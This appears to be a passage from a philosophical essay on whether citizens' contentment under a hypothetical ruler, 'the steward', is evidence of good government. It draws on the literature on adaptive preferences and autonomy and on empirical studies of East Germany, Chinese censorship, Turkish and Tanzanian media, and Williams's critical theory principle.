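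The practical danger is that somebody else will claim to know what people would choose. In *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism*, Mozaffar Qizilbash warns that stricter requirements on which desires count encourage policies that override what people actually want. He adds that a planner cannot use highly idealized preferences in practice, although in principle they could justify a great deal of interference.

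### Lives that change what a person values

The woman who once hoped to sit in parliament trained as a midwife after the steward abolished it, and she now cares more about her patients than about politics. If someone offered her a seat in a restored parliament, and she understood the offer and refused, her contentment would pass the test.

If parliament had survived, though, she might have become a legislator who would never give up her seat to deliver babies. In either life she would refuse the other, so she would have passed the test twenty years later whichever option the steward had closed.

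L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), studies choices of this kind. Becoming a parent, for example, may teach a person something she could not have learnt otherwise and change what she cares about. She can't rely on her present values to predict what the new life will be like for her, and afterwards she judges it by values that it has given her. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, argues that we risk incoherence if we hold both that preferences determine what is better for a person and that desires determine what is good for her.

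Rosa Terlazzo argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017) that an adaptive preference can be good for the person who now has it and bad for the person she was before. After a transformative experience, what she has come to prefer may suit her better than the alternative would, though her earlier self, with different values, might still have been better off with the alternative.

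If Terlazzo is right, we need the midwife's present values to decide what would benefit her now. Forcing her back into politics might be cruel. But she wanted to sit in parliament when the steward abolished it. The steward cannot excuse that decision by pointing out that she no longer minds, because the decision itself caused that change. To judge the steward's conduct, we would also have to know what she valued at the time.

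### Disabled people who say their lives are good

The counterfactual test can also lead people to dismiss sincere testimony that they ought to believe. Suppose a man in the steward's country, blind from birth, says he has a good life and does not wish he could see. A sceptic replies that the man would want sight if he could have it and knew what it was like, so his contentment is adapted. The sceptic is assuming the result of the test, because he has not offered the man sight or observed his choice.

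Elizabeth Barnes defends the view that disability is a mere difference, which does not by itself make a person worse off. The opposing view is that it is a bad difference. Many disabled people say that they value being disabled, and Barnes's *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009) objects to dismissing that testimony as a product of adaptive preferences. Calling a preference adaptive assumes that the person has settled for something worse, but whether disability is worse is the point in dispute. Her *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu* describes sceptics who doubt that a majority's intuitions offer much insight into a minority's well-being. Most sighted people have never been blind, so they fail the test's requirement of understanding as badly as the blind man does.

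The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* reports that the assumption that disabled people are badly off has played a part in denying life-saving treatment to disabled infants and in giving disabled lives lower priority in health care. A steward that distrusted disabled citizens' reports of satisfaction might make the same mistake and cut their care, believing their lives were worth less than they thought.

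Critics can accept the testimony and still resist Barnes's conclusion. The blind man is an authority on whether he enjoys and values his life, but he has no special authority on whether it is better or worse than a sighted life he has never led. Barnes also has to interpret such testimony rather than take it all at face value, because people who celebrate their disabilities seem to regard them as good, while she holds only that they are neutral.

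Barnes faces a harder problem in explaining why we should trust the blind man but not the widows near Calcutta who did not call themselves ill. I think the best answer is that independent evidence showed the widows were in poorer health. Without such evidence of a loss, people who are sincerely content should get the benefit of the doubt. Stramondo (2021) reaches a compatible conclusion in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*. He argues that neither of the two main accounts of adaptive preferences, one based on autonomy and the other on well-being, supports the blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their own lives.

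Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to a person's own interests from those that are a poor guide to just policy. A preference of the second kind need not be irrational. Suppose the blind man no longer wants to travel because the steward's trains have no spoken announcements. He may have arranged an excellent life at home and be right to prefer it, but the steward should still have made the trains usable. An observer can criticise the steward without telling the man he is mistaken about his life.

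### What people do when a closed option opens

The easiest way to apply the test is to ask people to imagine having more options, but they answer while those options are still closed to them, so their predictions may be affected by the same adaptation the test is meant to detect. Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?* describes research in which people who had failed at first underestimated how good it would feel to succeed. The fox would probably underestimate how much he would enjoy the grapes, too. Researchers can also tell people about alternatives without providing them, but the test requires the alternative y to be available.

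Emigrants have more options, but their choices are poor evidence about what those who stayed would want, because people who leave a country are likely to be those who liked it least. Choices are more informative when an option opens to a whole population at once, as happened in East Germany.

The East German government opened its border in November 1989, after decades of communist rule. In March 1990, 93 per cent of eligible voters voted in a free parliamentary election. The alliance that promised rapid unification with West Germany won 48 per cent of the vote, while the former ruling party, under a new name, won 16 per cent. Even if East Germans had been content under the old system, most did not choose to keep it. But they were voting for West German money and wages as well as political freedom, so we can't tell how many would have chosen freedom alone.

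The evidence from life satisfaction was less clear. A national panel survey began interviewing East Germans in June 1990, too late to record how they had felt before the border opened. Their average satisfaction fell sharply by 1991, as many lost their jobs, and then recovered over the following years. An observer who compared only 1990 with 1991 might have concluded that East Germans had made a mistake. But the counterfactual test depends only on whether people would choose y, not on whether they are more satisfied immediately afterwards.

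Estimates differ on how much of the recovery was due to money. In *Money Does Matter!*, Frijters, Haisken-DeNew and Shields (2004) attributed 35 to 40 per cent of the rise in East Germans' satisfaction after reunification to higher household incomes. In another 2004 paper, *Investigating the Patterns and Determinants of Life Satisfaction in Germany Following Reunification*, the same economists used a different method and attributed only about 12 per cent to income. They attributed most of the improvement to better general circumstances, such as greater political freedom. Many such circumstances improved for everybody at about the same time, so this finding does not isolate the value of freedom.

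Political preferences changed more slowly than the options did. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used surveys from 1997 and 2002 to compare East and West Germans' views on whether the state or private individuals should provide for people who are, for example, old, ill or unemployed. East Germans were more in favour of state provision, even after allowing for poorer people having more to gain from it. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. Views in the East were moving towards those in the West, and the economists estimated that complete convergence would take one to two generations. About two-thirds of the movement came from people changing their minds, and the rest from younger people replacing older ones.

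Communism may not explain the whole difference. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) showed that the two regions already differed before the Second World War. It also notes that about a fifth of East Germany's population left for the West before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and that these people were not typical. If people who disliked state control were more likely to leave, the remaining population would have favoured it more even if communism had changed nobody's mind.

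Even if communism caused much of the difference, East Germans' preferences weren't necessarily adaptive in a way that should make us distrust them. John Stuart Mill thought that the best judge of two pleasures is someone who has experienced both. By 1997, older East Germans had lived under two economic systems, while most West Germans had lived under only one. Some East Germans may have learnt from experience that state provision has real advantages, while others may merely have been used to it, and the surveys can't distinguish between the two groups. Elster, though, would expect a preference based only on habit to fade.

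Contentment under a bad ruler passes the counterfactual test much more easily when preferences persist after new options open. If someone abandons x as soon as y becomes available, her contentment did depend on lacking y. If she keeps x, she may really prefer it, or the years without y may have shaped her in ways that access to y cannot quickly undo. Suppose a treaty forces the steward to reopen the universities, and few adults have enrolled three years later. If that result has a probability of 0.8 under a good steward and 0.6 under a bad one, it multiplies the odds of good rule by only 1.33, raising the probability from 53 per cent after the satisfaction survey to 60 per cent. Heavy enrolment, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, would halve the odds and lower the probability from 53 to 36 per cent. These figures are again only illustrative.

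An observer could learn more by comparing generations. A citizen of sixty formed most of her political preferences before the steward took power, while the woman of twenty-two has lived under it almost all her life. If the treaty also restored elections, and most older people voted but most younger people didn't, the difference would suggest that life under the steward had weakened the desire to vote. Older people also vote more in many democracies, so the observer would have to compare the gap with the usual one in the neighboring country.

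## Asking whether people know the alternatives

Few rulers would reopen a university or a border to let an observer see who wanted to use it, so it is much easier to find out what people know about countries where those options exist. Under the option-awareness test, people's contentment is stronger evidence of good government if they know how people in other countries live and what the governments there do. The woman of twenty-two who has never thought of leaving may believe that every country closed its universities long ago. If she learns that most countries still have them, and what students do there, and remains as satisfied as before, her satisfaction is slightly stronger evidence of good government.

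Asking whether people know the alternatives helps only if such knowledge reduces satisfaction more under a bad steward than under a good one. In the earlier example, high satisfaction had a probability of 0.9 under a good steward and 0.8 under a bad one whose citizens had adapted, so it raised belief in good rule from 50 to 53 per cent. If, again only for illustration, the probabilities among well-informed citizens are 0.85 and 0.6, the likelihood ratio is 1.42 and belief rises to 59 per cent. But if knowledge makes people more demanding whoever governs them, and reduces both of the original probabilities by 0.1, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.7 = 1.14, barely above the original 1.125.

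People can also be aware of an alternative to different degrees. They may have access to information about it but never read it, or they may read it but be unable to imagine living that way themselves. A farm worker in the steward's country might read every week about elections in a neighboring country and still think of voting as something foreigners do.

### Access without use in Beijing

*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang 2018; journal version 2019) tested whether access to uncensored news leads people to read it. China blocks many foreign news sites, but software to get round the block is cheap. Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing, excluded the 331 who already used such software, and divided the rest into groups at random. Some students carried on as before. Others received eighteen months' free use of one of the best products, and about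 two-thirds of these were also encouraged to read foreign news for four months.

Despite repeated reminders, only 55 per cent of the students who received access alone activated the software. They were not simply ignoring the researchers' messages, since 86 per cent of students who won a free video-streaming subscription activated it within a week. Even among frequent users of the software, fewer than 5 per cent regularly read foreign news.

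The encouragement had two stages. For two months, newsletters told students about blocked news sites and pointed out that foreign and Chinese media often reported sensitive events differently. This had no noticeable effect on what they read. For the next two months, students could earn $2.50 on each of four quizzes by finding an answer on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition. Those who had activated the software then spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the site. They kept reading it for the following year, especially in weeks when it covered events that Chinese media ignored. At the end, about 23 per cent of the encouraged students paid to renew their access.

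Almost all the students knew about censorship from the start. Chen and Yang think they did not look for foreign news mainly because they underestimated how much they would learn from it. A person can know that her news is incomplete without knowing what is missing or whether it matters.

By the end, students who had received both access and encouragement rated the government's economic performance 1.25 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than the other students did. They rated its political performance 1.31 points lower and trusted the central government 1.58 points less. The changes were larger among students who had started with a more favourable view of the government. Students who received the encouragement without the software hardly differed from those who received neither, so the effect seems to have come from the reading itself rather than from the researchers' evident interest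 in foreign news. When Chen and Yang asked about trust in the government indirectly, they got almost the same answers as when they asked directly, so fear probably did not distort the results much.

The experiment also provides some evidence that more students could imagine living under another government than trying to change their own. Among those who had not received both access and encouragement, 21 per cent planned to apply to graduate schools abroad. Receiving both raised this by 13.5 percentage points. It also made students more likely to think that China's political system needed fundamental changes, but no more likely to take part in protests.

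These were students at selective universities, reading mostly one newspaper, and about a quarter left the study before it ended. But if even they ignored free access, an open internet in the steward's country would be weak evidence that its citizens know the alternatives. We also can't assume that a few curious readers will inform everyone else. If a student had learnt about a sensitive event from foreign news, her roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

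### Why the facts can raise or lower approval

Learning about other countries can also improve people's opinion of their own. *International Knowledge and Domestic Evaluations in a Changing Society* (Huang 2015) found that Chinese people who overestimated social and economic conditions abroad thought worse of China and its government. When Huang corrected their mistakes, their opinion of China improved. *Study* (UC Merced 2015), an account of the research published by Huang's university, attributes many people's poor knowledge of foreign countries to misinformation in Chinese media, particularly online. So a country with strict censorship can still have many people who overestimate how good life is elsewhere.

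Huang gave people the facts directly, which tests how they respond to information but not whether they would look for it. In *Who Wants to Leave China?*, Huang found the same pattern in people's interest in emigrating. Those who overestimated conditions abroad were keener to go, and correcting them made them less keen.

In *Information from Abroad*, an experiment with 1,200 Chinese internet users, those who thought poorly of the regime were more inclined to choose articles that praised foreign countries or criticised China. Yet reading fairly positive foreign coverage of other countries could improve their opinion of China, perhaps because even favourable journalism is more sober than the rumours they had believed.

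A little algebra shows why the same kind of information can have opposite effects. Suppose a citizen gives the steward's hospitals a score of s out of 10 and believes that the hospitals next door deserve a score of n. If she judges by comparison, her approval is s − n. She then learns that the hospitals next door really deserve a score of t. Her approval changes by

(s − t) − (s − n) = n − t.

The steward's score, s, cancels out of the change in a respondent's approval. If she had imagined that the neighbours' hospitals deserved an 8 and learns that they deserve a 5, her approval rises by 3. If she had imagined a 4, it falls by 1. The change measures how wrong she was about the neighbours and is the same whether the steward's hospitals are excellent or dreadful.

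Real information often changes s as well. The Beijing students read about events in China that the domestic media had left out, so some of their new dissatisfaction probably came from learning what their own government had done. Dissatisfaction of that kind is much better evidence about a ruler than disappointment at learning that foreigners are richer. If an observer informed the steward's citizens and their approval fell, the observer would have to ask which facts had changed their minds.

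### East Germans who watched Western television

Young East Germans probably had more exposure to the alternative than any other population in these studies. Most had West German television at home, in their own language, and it covered East German politics as well as life in the West. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, found that it helped stabilize the communist regime, although many scholars had assumed that it undermined it.

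They used a survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, from the winter of 1988–89. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would not have been informative, because people who disliked the regime might have been more likely to watch. But hills and distance prevented most people in the Dresden district from receiving the broadcasts, whatever their politics. About 98 per cent of respondents in the other districts watched at least occasionally, compared with about a third in the Dresden district. In its simplest form, the calculation is

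effect of watching = (support elsewhere − support in Dresden) ÷ (share watching elsewhere − share watching in Dresden).

The share watching differed by about 0.66, so a gap of 0.14 points in how attached people felt to East Germany implies that watching raised attachment by about 0.2 points. After Kern and Hainmueller adjusted for respondents' backgrounds, the estimates for three measures of support were between 0.19 and 0.26 points on a four-point scale.

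The method assumes that Dresden differed from other districts only in its television reception. Kern and Hainmueller found that living conditions there were similar, as were the 1946 election results, from before anyone had television. East Germans also rarely moved house, so few people could have left Dresden for better programmes.

The most likely explanation is that people watched for entertainment. Viewers were about 0.4 points more satisfied, on a five-point scale, with the ways they could spend their free time. There was weaker evidence that seeing crime and unemployment in the West had made it less appealing to them. Viewers' attachment to West Germany was lower, but by less than half as many points, and the difference was not statistically significant.

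People's behavior was consistent with their survey answers. Between 1985 and 1988, applications to leave East Germany averaged 6.0 per thousand residents in Dresden district counties without Western television and 2.8 in those with at least some reception. Applicants risked losing their jobs or being prosecuted, so they had presumably imagined themselves living in the West. The comparison includes only sixteen counties, but the difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that television made people desperate to leave.

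The option-awareness test would therefore have favoured the East German regime, because its young people had seen a great deal of the alternative and those who had seen it supported the regime more. Yet little more than a year after the survey, East Germans as a whole voted for rapid unification. They had seen the West on television every evening, but as entertainment rather than as an option open to them.

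### Newspapers that move readers in either direction

Two recent experiments tested political news more directly. In *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,720 people in Türkiye. For seven months, most government supporters in the experimental groups followed an anti-government news outlet, and most opponents followed a pro-government one. Participants saw posts on social media, received weekly headlines, and could win rewards in monthly quizzes.

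Both groups' political views moved towards those of the outlets they followed. Anti-government news reduced intentions to vote for the ruling party by 6 percentage points, and pro-government news increased them by 5. But only pro-government news still affected people's attitudes to the party a year after the experiment ended. The pro-government outlets covered a wider range of subjects, and more of their stories took the other side's view. Readers came to find these outlets more informative and entertaining. Because the two groups lived under the same government over the same months, its conduct cannot explain why one group's approval rose while the other's fell.

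The other experiment, reported in *The Effects of Independent Media Under Self-Censorship* (Rahmani, 2026), took place in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania's largest city. Rahmani offered 140 residents a month's free subscription through a newspaper app. Half could read all 31 newspapers on the app, while the others received only a farming publication. About half of those with full access read at least one issue, and these readers averaged sixteen issues, mostly from newspapers the state did not own.

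Readers of the independent newspapers learnt more about current events, including some that embarrassed the government. They also became more favourable towards its electoral reforms and its response to recent floods. The change came mainly from people who usually got their news online, where coverage was much more critical of the government than in the newspapers. The final survey included only 116 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that learning more about a government does not always make people more critical of it.

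| People and information | What the study measured | Change in approval of the government |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing students, access to foreign news | Access | Little or none |
| Beijing students, access and encouragement | Use | Fell |
| Chinese people who thought too well of life abroad, corrections | Response to facts | Rose |
| Young East Germans, Western television | Use, mostly for entertainment | Rose |
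| Turkish government supporters, critical news | Use | Fell, but not lastingly |
| Turkish government opponents, friendly news | Use | Rose, for at least a year |
| Tanzanian city residents, cautious independent newspapers | Access and use | Rose |

If approval falls when people learn about the alternatives, their earlier approval may have rested on a factual mistake rather than on adapted preferences. For example, someone may be grateful that the steward's hospitals treat the poor because she wrongly believes that hospitals in neighbouring territories turn them away. Once she learns the truth, she may be less grateful even though her preferences have not changed.

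Stable approval does not guarantee that people's contentment was sound, either. A man of fifty who once hoped to emigrate may know how people live across the border. He lost interest because he could not go, so another article about wages there will hardly affect him. His contentment passes the option-awareness test even though it rests on an adaptive preference, and only an open border would reveal whether he would still choose to stay. The test is better at detecting contentment that depends on ignorance than contentment that depends on lost desires.

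### Which alternatives make a fair comparison

The steward would look good beside a country at war and bad beside a rich country with a long tradition of competent government. Observers should instead use countries that had similar incomes, resources and problems twenty years ago, since the steward is responsible only for what happened afterwards. A country with its own gas field would be a better comparison than a neighbour without one. Observers should choose the countries before they know how people will react, or critics and defenders will each pick countries that support their view.

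People also need to know about ordinary lives. The woman who runs a pumping station would learn little from a television drama about surgeons, and more from someone who does her job abroad and can describe the hours, the rent and what happens when she complains about her boss. In 1972, East Germany agreed to a policy that made it easier for West Germans to visit. *The Effects of Across-Regime Interpersonal Contact on the Support for Authoritarian Regimes* (Stegmann, 2018) studies how that policy affected political attitudes. A visiting cousin can answer questions that no broadcaster thought of and make it easier to imagine living as she does, though cousins sometimes exaggerate how well they are doing.

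Good newspapers can also create a misleading comparison. Chen and Yang paid students for accurate economic forecasts, and those who had been encouraged to read foreign news became too pessimistic about the Chinese stock market. Their forecasts of American growth also became more optimistic and less accurate. Newspapers report problems more than successes, and people who read a foreign newspaper about their own country may learn more about its failures than about those of the newspaper's home country. The steward's citizens would need comparable information about both places, including what they would lose by changing places with their neighbours.

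### When the ruler controls the information

A ruler can mislead people about the alternatives without publishing anything false. Fang (2022), in *Praise from the International Community*, identified 723 foreign experts, from 67 countries, whom major Chinese news outlets had cited praising China. The quotations could all be genuine and still mislead readers about what foreigners think, if the outlets left out the experts who disagreed. The steward could likewise publish truthful letters from emigrants who regretted leaving and none from those who were glad they went.

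The steward might even welcome outside media for the wrong reason, which is to keep people content. In the East German town of Weissenberg, residents put up an illegal satellite dish to receive Western television. Kern and Hainmueller found records in which local officials who wanted to keep the dish reported that people were "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. In August 1988, the East German leadership lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes. If the steward let in foreign entertainment to keep people content, its defenders would be partly right to describe the citizens as well informed.

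Attentive people can still learn something from filtered news. In *Still Watching, Less Persuaded*, an experiment with 1,176 Russians, some participants spent four weeks analysing how state television reported events. Two weeks later, they supported the regime less, even those who had not been asked to study any other source. But the effect occurred mainly among people who were already sceptical, so such analysis would not help much with citizens who had never thought of doubting the ruler.

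Most people would need an independent source, and private ownership alone would not make it independent. Tanzania's government suspended *The Citizen*, a privately owned newspaper, for a week in 2019. In an average month before the suspension, the newspaper published more negative than positive articles about the regime. Afterwards, it published more positive ones. Board members told Rahmani that the ruling party called when an article crossed the line, and might also call if the newspaper neglected the party's message for too many days. A source that reported on the steward would need money and legal protection that the steward could not take away. It would also need its own way of reaching readers, since a steward that controlled search results could hide an article without banning it.

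Using a foreign government's media would only replace one interested party with another. *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), an experiment in nineteen countries, found that the Chinese government's messages can persuade foreigners that its political system is superior. If the steward's citizens got their information from a neighboring government, their approval of the steward might fall only because that government is good at persuasion. Several sources with different owners and biases would be safer.

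People must also want to read the outlets available to them. The Turkish results suggest that an outlet covering little except the government's faults will have a narrower effect than one offering variety, though variety costs money. The Beijing students needed small payments before they discovered that foreign news was worth their time. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang said in an American Economic Association summary of the study. But whoever tells people where to look also influences what they find, so the steward should not do it.

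An outside organisation could randomly assign citizens to receive subscriptions to several independent sources, with small rewards for reading them. Random assignment matters because people who seek out such information are unusual. The Beijing students who already used the software came from richer and better-connected families than the rest. Before asking about satisfaction, the organisation should test what people have learnt, using questions with known answers. Chen and Yang included an invented protest, the "Tomorrow Revolution", to check whether students would falsely claim to know about it, and almost none did. The steward should not know who is taking part, because it could give those people better news, or better hospitals, than everyone else.

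## Asking how the contentment was formed

The fifty-year-old man who once hoped to emigrate may stay content however much he learns about life abroad, and nobody can know what he would do if the border opened. But an observer could still ask how he came to lose interest in leaving.

### Drifting into contentment and choosing it

Suppose the man never decided to give up on emigrating, but a few years after the border closed he was telling people that foreign cities were dirty and that he would have hated living in one. His neighbour had also hoped to leave. She saw that the border would stay closed, decided that her longing was spoiling her life, and set out to want other things. She took on an allotment, joined a choir, and after some years noticed that she no longer envied people abroad. Both now say they are satisfied and would rather stay.

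In Elster's terms, the man has an adaptive preference, while his neighbour has practised character planning. Elster thinks character planning can make a person more autonomous, and Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* quotes him approving of the old doctrine that freedom is the ability to embrace the inevitable. He observes that people with adaptive preferences tend to give up more than their circumstances require, and usually adapt by belittling what they can't have. Character planners instead try to fit their wants exactly to what is possible, usually by learning to value what they can have.

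These are only tendencies, and a clumsy planner could overshoot too. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy and that character planning need not. But he argues that Elster never explains why, since in both, preferences change because of what people believe they cannot have. Colburn finds three possible explanations in Elster's work and rejects them all.

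One difference is that adaptation is, in Elster's words, a "purely causal process", whereas in character planning people deliberately shape their own characters. But the neighbour's decision also had causes, such as her temperament and perhaps a book about the Stoics. Character planning is as causal as adaptation unless it is exempt from the laws of physics, which Elster does not argue.

Another possible difference is that the neighbour knew what she was doing and the man did not. This sounds more promising, but people form most of their preferences without noticing. Nobody has to cultivate a desire for food, and hardly anyone has to cultivate one for sleep. If forming a preference unconsciously were enough to make it suspect, acting on ordinary desires for food and sleep would threaten our autonomy.

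Elster also suggests that drives shape adaptive preferences, while "meta-preferences", or preferences about one's own preferences, guide character planning. The neighbour had a meta-preference, since he wanted to stop wanting to leave. This distinction fits the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's theory of autonomy, which holds that autonomous people can reflect on their desires and accept or change them in light of these higher-order preferences.

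Colburn's main objection comes from a case that Marilyn Friedman used against Dworkin in 1986. A woman's upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband. She strongly prefers not to wash the dishes, but she wishes she had no such disobedient preferences. On Dworkin's theory, she would become more autonomous by getting rid of her reluctance. Friedman thinks the reluctance may be more truly her own than the wish to be obedient.

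Colburn adds that the wish to be obedient could itself be adaptive. In a society that offers little to independent-minded women, a woman may come to want to be someone who doesn't want independence. If she then loses her dislike of washing up, Elster's distinction would classify the change as character planning, because a higher-order preference produced it. The distinction also misclassifies some deliberate changes as adaptive. Someone who is always hungry might deliberately acquire a taste for cheap food so that she can eat as much as possible. A basic drive shapes her preferences, but she knows what she is doing and why.

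### Influences that work only while hidden

Colburn's own explanation starts from autonomy, defined as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. People do not decide for themselves when their preferences result from covert influence, meaning a cause that works only while the person is unaware of it. A cause that merely happens to be unknown does not count. Colburn describes a gifted geneticist and pianist who goes into cancer research without ever consciously weighing science against music. She could have explained her choice if asked, and thinking about it would not have undermined it.

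Subliminal advertising is different because it can fully explain a sincere preference only as long as the audience doesn't know about it. In an example that Colburn takes from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema inserts single frames of ice cream into a film, and the audience comes out at the interval wanting some. They think they want it because it tastes good. If someone tells them about the images, they may still want ice cream, but either they find their own reasons for wanting it or the desire becomes a craving they would rather be without.

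The same is true of Elster's fox. He can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he realises that his only reason for believing it is that he can't reach them. Nor could the man of fifty go on believing that foreign cities are dirty if he realised that he had started to believe it when the border closed and had no evidence for it. His neighbour can fully explain how she came to be content and still be just as content. Colburn concludes that adaptation is always covert and that character planning never is.

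Character planners can even use covert methods. If the neighbour had tried and failed to lose interest in leaving, she might have hired an expert in covert persuasion to remove that interest. Colburn would still call this character planning, because the neighbour openly decided to change her preference. A steward could offer such a service to citizens who asked for it, but providing it unasked to the whole population would not be character planning, because the citizens would not have made that decision.

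Colburn's claim that adaptation is always covert is probably too strong, because it depends on the fox's false belief about the grapes. Many people stop wanting things without deceiving themselves about them. In one such process, which Breakey calls Hellenistic adaptation after the Stoics and Epicureans, a person stops wanting something because the desire was making her unhappy and she had little chance of satisfying it. This can happen deliberately, as in a Stoic's training, or without reflection, as in getting over a former lover. A man might lose interest in emigrating this way without knowing why, but the change would not depend on his ignorance. On learning the cause, he might say he was well rid of the idea.

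Breakey distinguishes Hellenistic adaptation from four other changes that people often confuse with it. Each might lead a citizen to say something different about emigrating. The last column of the table gives predictions, not findings.

| What the citizen says | What has happened | Likely effect of learning the cause |
|---|---|---|
| "I was miserable while I wanted to go, and now I don't want to" | Hellenistic adaptation | Little |
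| "Nobody could enjoy living there" | Sour grapes: she believes it only because she can't go | The belief loses its support |
| "The very thought of the place disgusts me" | She has got into the habit of dwelling on its faults | The disgust may fade, especially if the border opens |
| "I'd like to go, but it would be wrong" | She has come to think the desire immoral | Depends on whether she has other grounds for thinking so |
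| "I'd like to go, but what I want doesn't matter" | Resignation | She still wants to go, and may become angry |

Breakey thinks many of Nussbaum's and Sen's cases are resignation. Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman in an abusive marriage, who seems to have found the abuse painful and bad but thought women had to put up with it. She did not prefer to be abused. Surveys should be better at detecting resignation than the other changes, since resigned people are still unhappy and may well say so if they answer sincerely.

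### What people think of their own history

One way to check whether a preference is really someone's own is to tell her how it arose and see what she says. John Christman, who has written on autonomy and personal history, proposed that a preference fails this kind of test if the person would reject it on learning where it came from. According to Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, what matters for Christman is whether the person feels alienated. The man of fifty's dislike of foreign cities fails the test if, on hearing how it arose, he feels that he has been fooling himself and disowns it.

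Donald Bruckner, who has defended adaptive preferences, sets an easier test. According to Breakey, Bruckner considers an adaptive preference rational if the person would endorse it after examining it and her reasons for holding it. She need not have acquired it autonomously, as long as she could keep it autonomously.

Breakey's example is Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. Now an adult and free of them, she still loves the game. She passes Bruckner's test and could also pass Christman's, since people can hate how they acquired a taste without rejecting the taste. Stopping her from playing would harm her. But her love of tennis is no defence of her parents, who would have treated her just as badly if she had grown up to hate it.

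Many citizens may be in Amy's position, including the midwife who once hoped to sit in parliament. Breakey also argues that an adapted preference can properly settle what happens to the person who holds it, but not which opportunities other people should have. If the midwife does not want to stand for election, nobody should make her, but her lack of interest is no reason to deny elections to her daughter.

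Breakey also expects most people to endorse preferences they formed in pursuit of their happiness, unless they were mistaken about what would make them happy. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus describes one such mistake, in which girls notice that men value them only for giving pleasure and so place all their hopes in adorning themselves. If such mistakes are uncommon, most adapted contentment will pass Bruckner's test under a bad steward as well as a good one, so passing will be weak evidence. It would be more informative if many citizens learnt how their contentment had come about and then rejected it.

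Friedman's obedient wife would pass both tests for the wrong reason. She endorses her wish to obey when asked to examine it, and she is grateful for her upbringing when told that it produced the wish. Something similar could happen in the steward's country if the schools taught that wanting political power was a childish trait that good citizens outgrow. A young teacher there might sometimes wish she could vote out the official who runs her district, then feel ashamed and try to suppress the wish. If an interviewer explained that she had learnt this shame at school, she might reply that the school was right to teach it.

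We can't easily repair the tests by requiring people to reflect with standards that nobody has influenced, because everyone gets standards from somewhere. Colburn's idea of covert influence is more useful. We could tell the teacher that the steward added the lesson to the syllabus in its fourth year to reduce demand for elections, and ask whether she still thinks ambition childish. If she changes her mind, the influence was covert. It may not have been if she keeps her view, although Colburn does not claim that freedom from covert influence is enough to make a preference independent.

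### When power produces its own approval

The young teacher's attitude would be easier to trust if she had learned it from her parents rather than from the steward, whose position it supports. For such cases, Bernard Williams proposed the critical theory principle, under which people's acceptance of a justification of power does not count if that same power produced the acceptance.

Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, starts from the assumption that might does not make right. A state that tells people it would be wrong to resist claims authority over them and so owes each of them a justification. We can't infer from their silence that they have received one, because coercive power can drill people into accepting that power. Williams's principle extends this reasoning to less obvious forms of pressure.

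Williams had explained his reason for the principle in a 2002 book, which Aytac (2022) quotes in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*. If people discover that they accept a moral claim only because someone's power made them accept it, they have no reason to keep accepting it. Williams imagines people who believe their society is just because their instructors say so, though the instructors have authority only because the society gave it to them. Once people ask whether they can assess the instructors independently, they may find that they have been trusting the system only on the word of those it put in authority. Rossi (2024), in *Critical Responsiveness*, compares this to a journal editor who asks an author to referee their own paper. The editor would be reckless to rely on the report, even though the author may know the work better than anyone.

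Williams was writing about whether a state has the right to rule, not whether it rules well, but his reasoning carries over. If the steward's schools would make 90 per cent of pupils approve of it whether it governed well or badly, their approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should count neither for nor against the steward. Rossi points out that discrediting people's reasons for supporting an institution does not show that the institution is bad, since there may be other arguments for it. Discovering that the steward had designed its schools to produce approval would be separate evidence about its conduct, and could well count against it.

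The principle applies most directly to surveys that ask people about their ruler. Someone can enjoy her work and her garden without accepting any justification, and lessons praising the steward may not have increased that enjoyment. The principle applies to her satisfaction when the steward's defenders treat it as consent to being ruled.

### Schools, news and ordinary upbringing

Aytac explains why indoctrination at school counts as a use of coercive power even if the lessons are gentle. The state can take children away from parents who refuse to send them to school, and the school can punish pupils who leave. Propaganda depends on coercion less directly. A government threatens independent newspapers, and readers who have never been threatened then see only what the government wants them to see.

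But nearly every state makes children go to school, and many people who believe in democracy learnt that belief there. If every belief that schools pass on fails the principle, hardly anyone's acceptance of any government counts. Williams admits that it is difficult to decide when power has "produced" acceptance in the relevant sense. He thinks some cases are easy, such as women's acceptance of theories that justify their subordination to men. Widely accepted religious rule is harder. He says we have to judge how far the best explanation of people's beliefs in such a case is that they keep the more powerful group in control.

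Rossi answers that we should be more suspicious the more unequally a society distributes power. Societies routinely pass on beliefs through their institutions, often harmlessly. But a child who learns in a strongly patriarchal family that "father knows best" has learnt it from an unreliable source, even if the father isn't lying, because powerful people can distort how others see society without meaning to. By this standard, we should be very suspicious of political lessons written by a steward that also sets the budget and strongly influences the news, even if it believes what it teaches.

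Williams's requirement that power be the "sole" reason for acceptance also helps. Suppose two schools in the steward's country both teach that the steward runs the hospitals well. One has pupils memorise this, while the other shows them how to find the death rates that foreign inspectors have compiled and compare them with those of similar countries. Pupils at the second school might still believe the claim because a teacher told them, but they could check it without relying on the steward, and some would.

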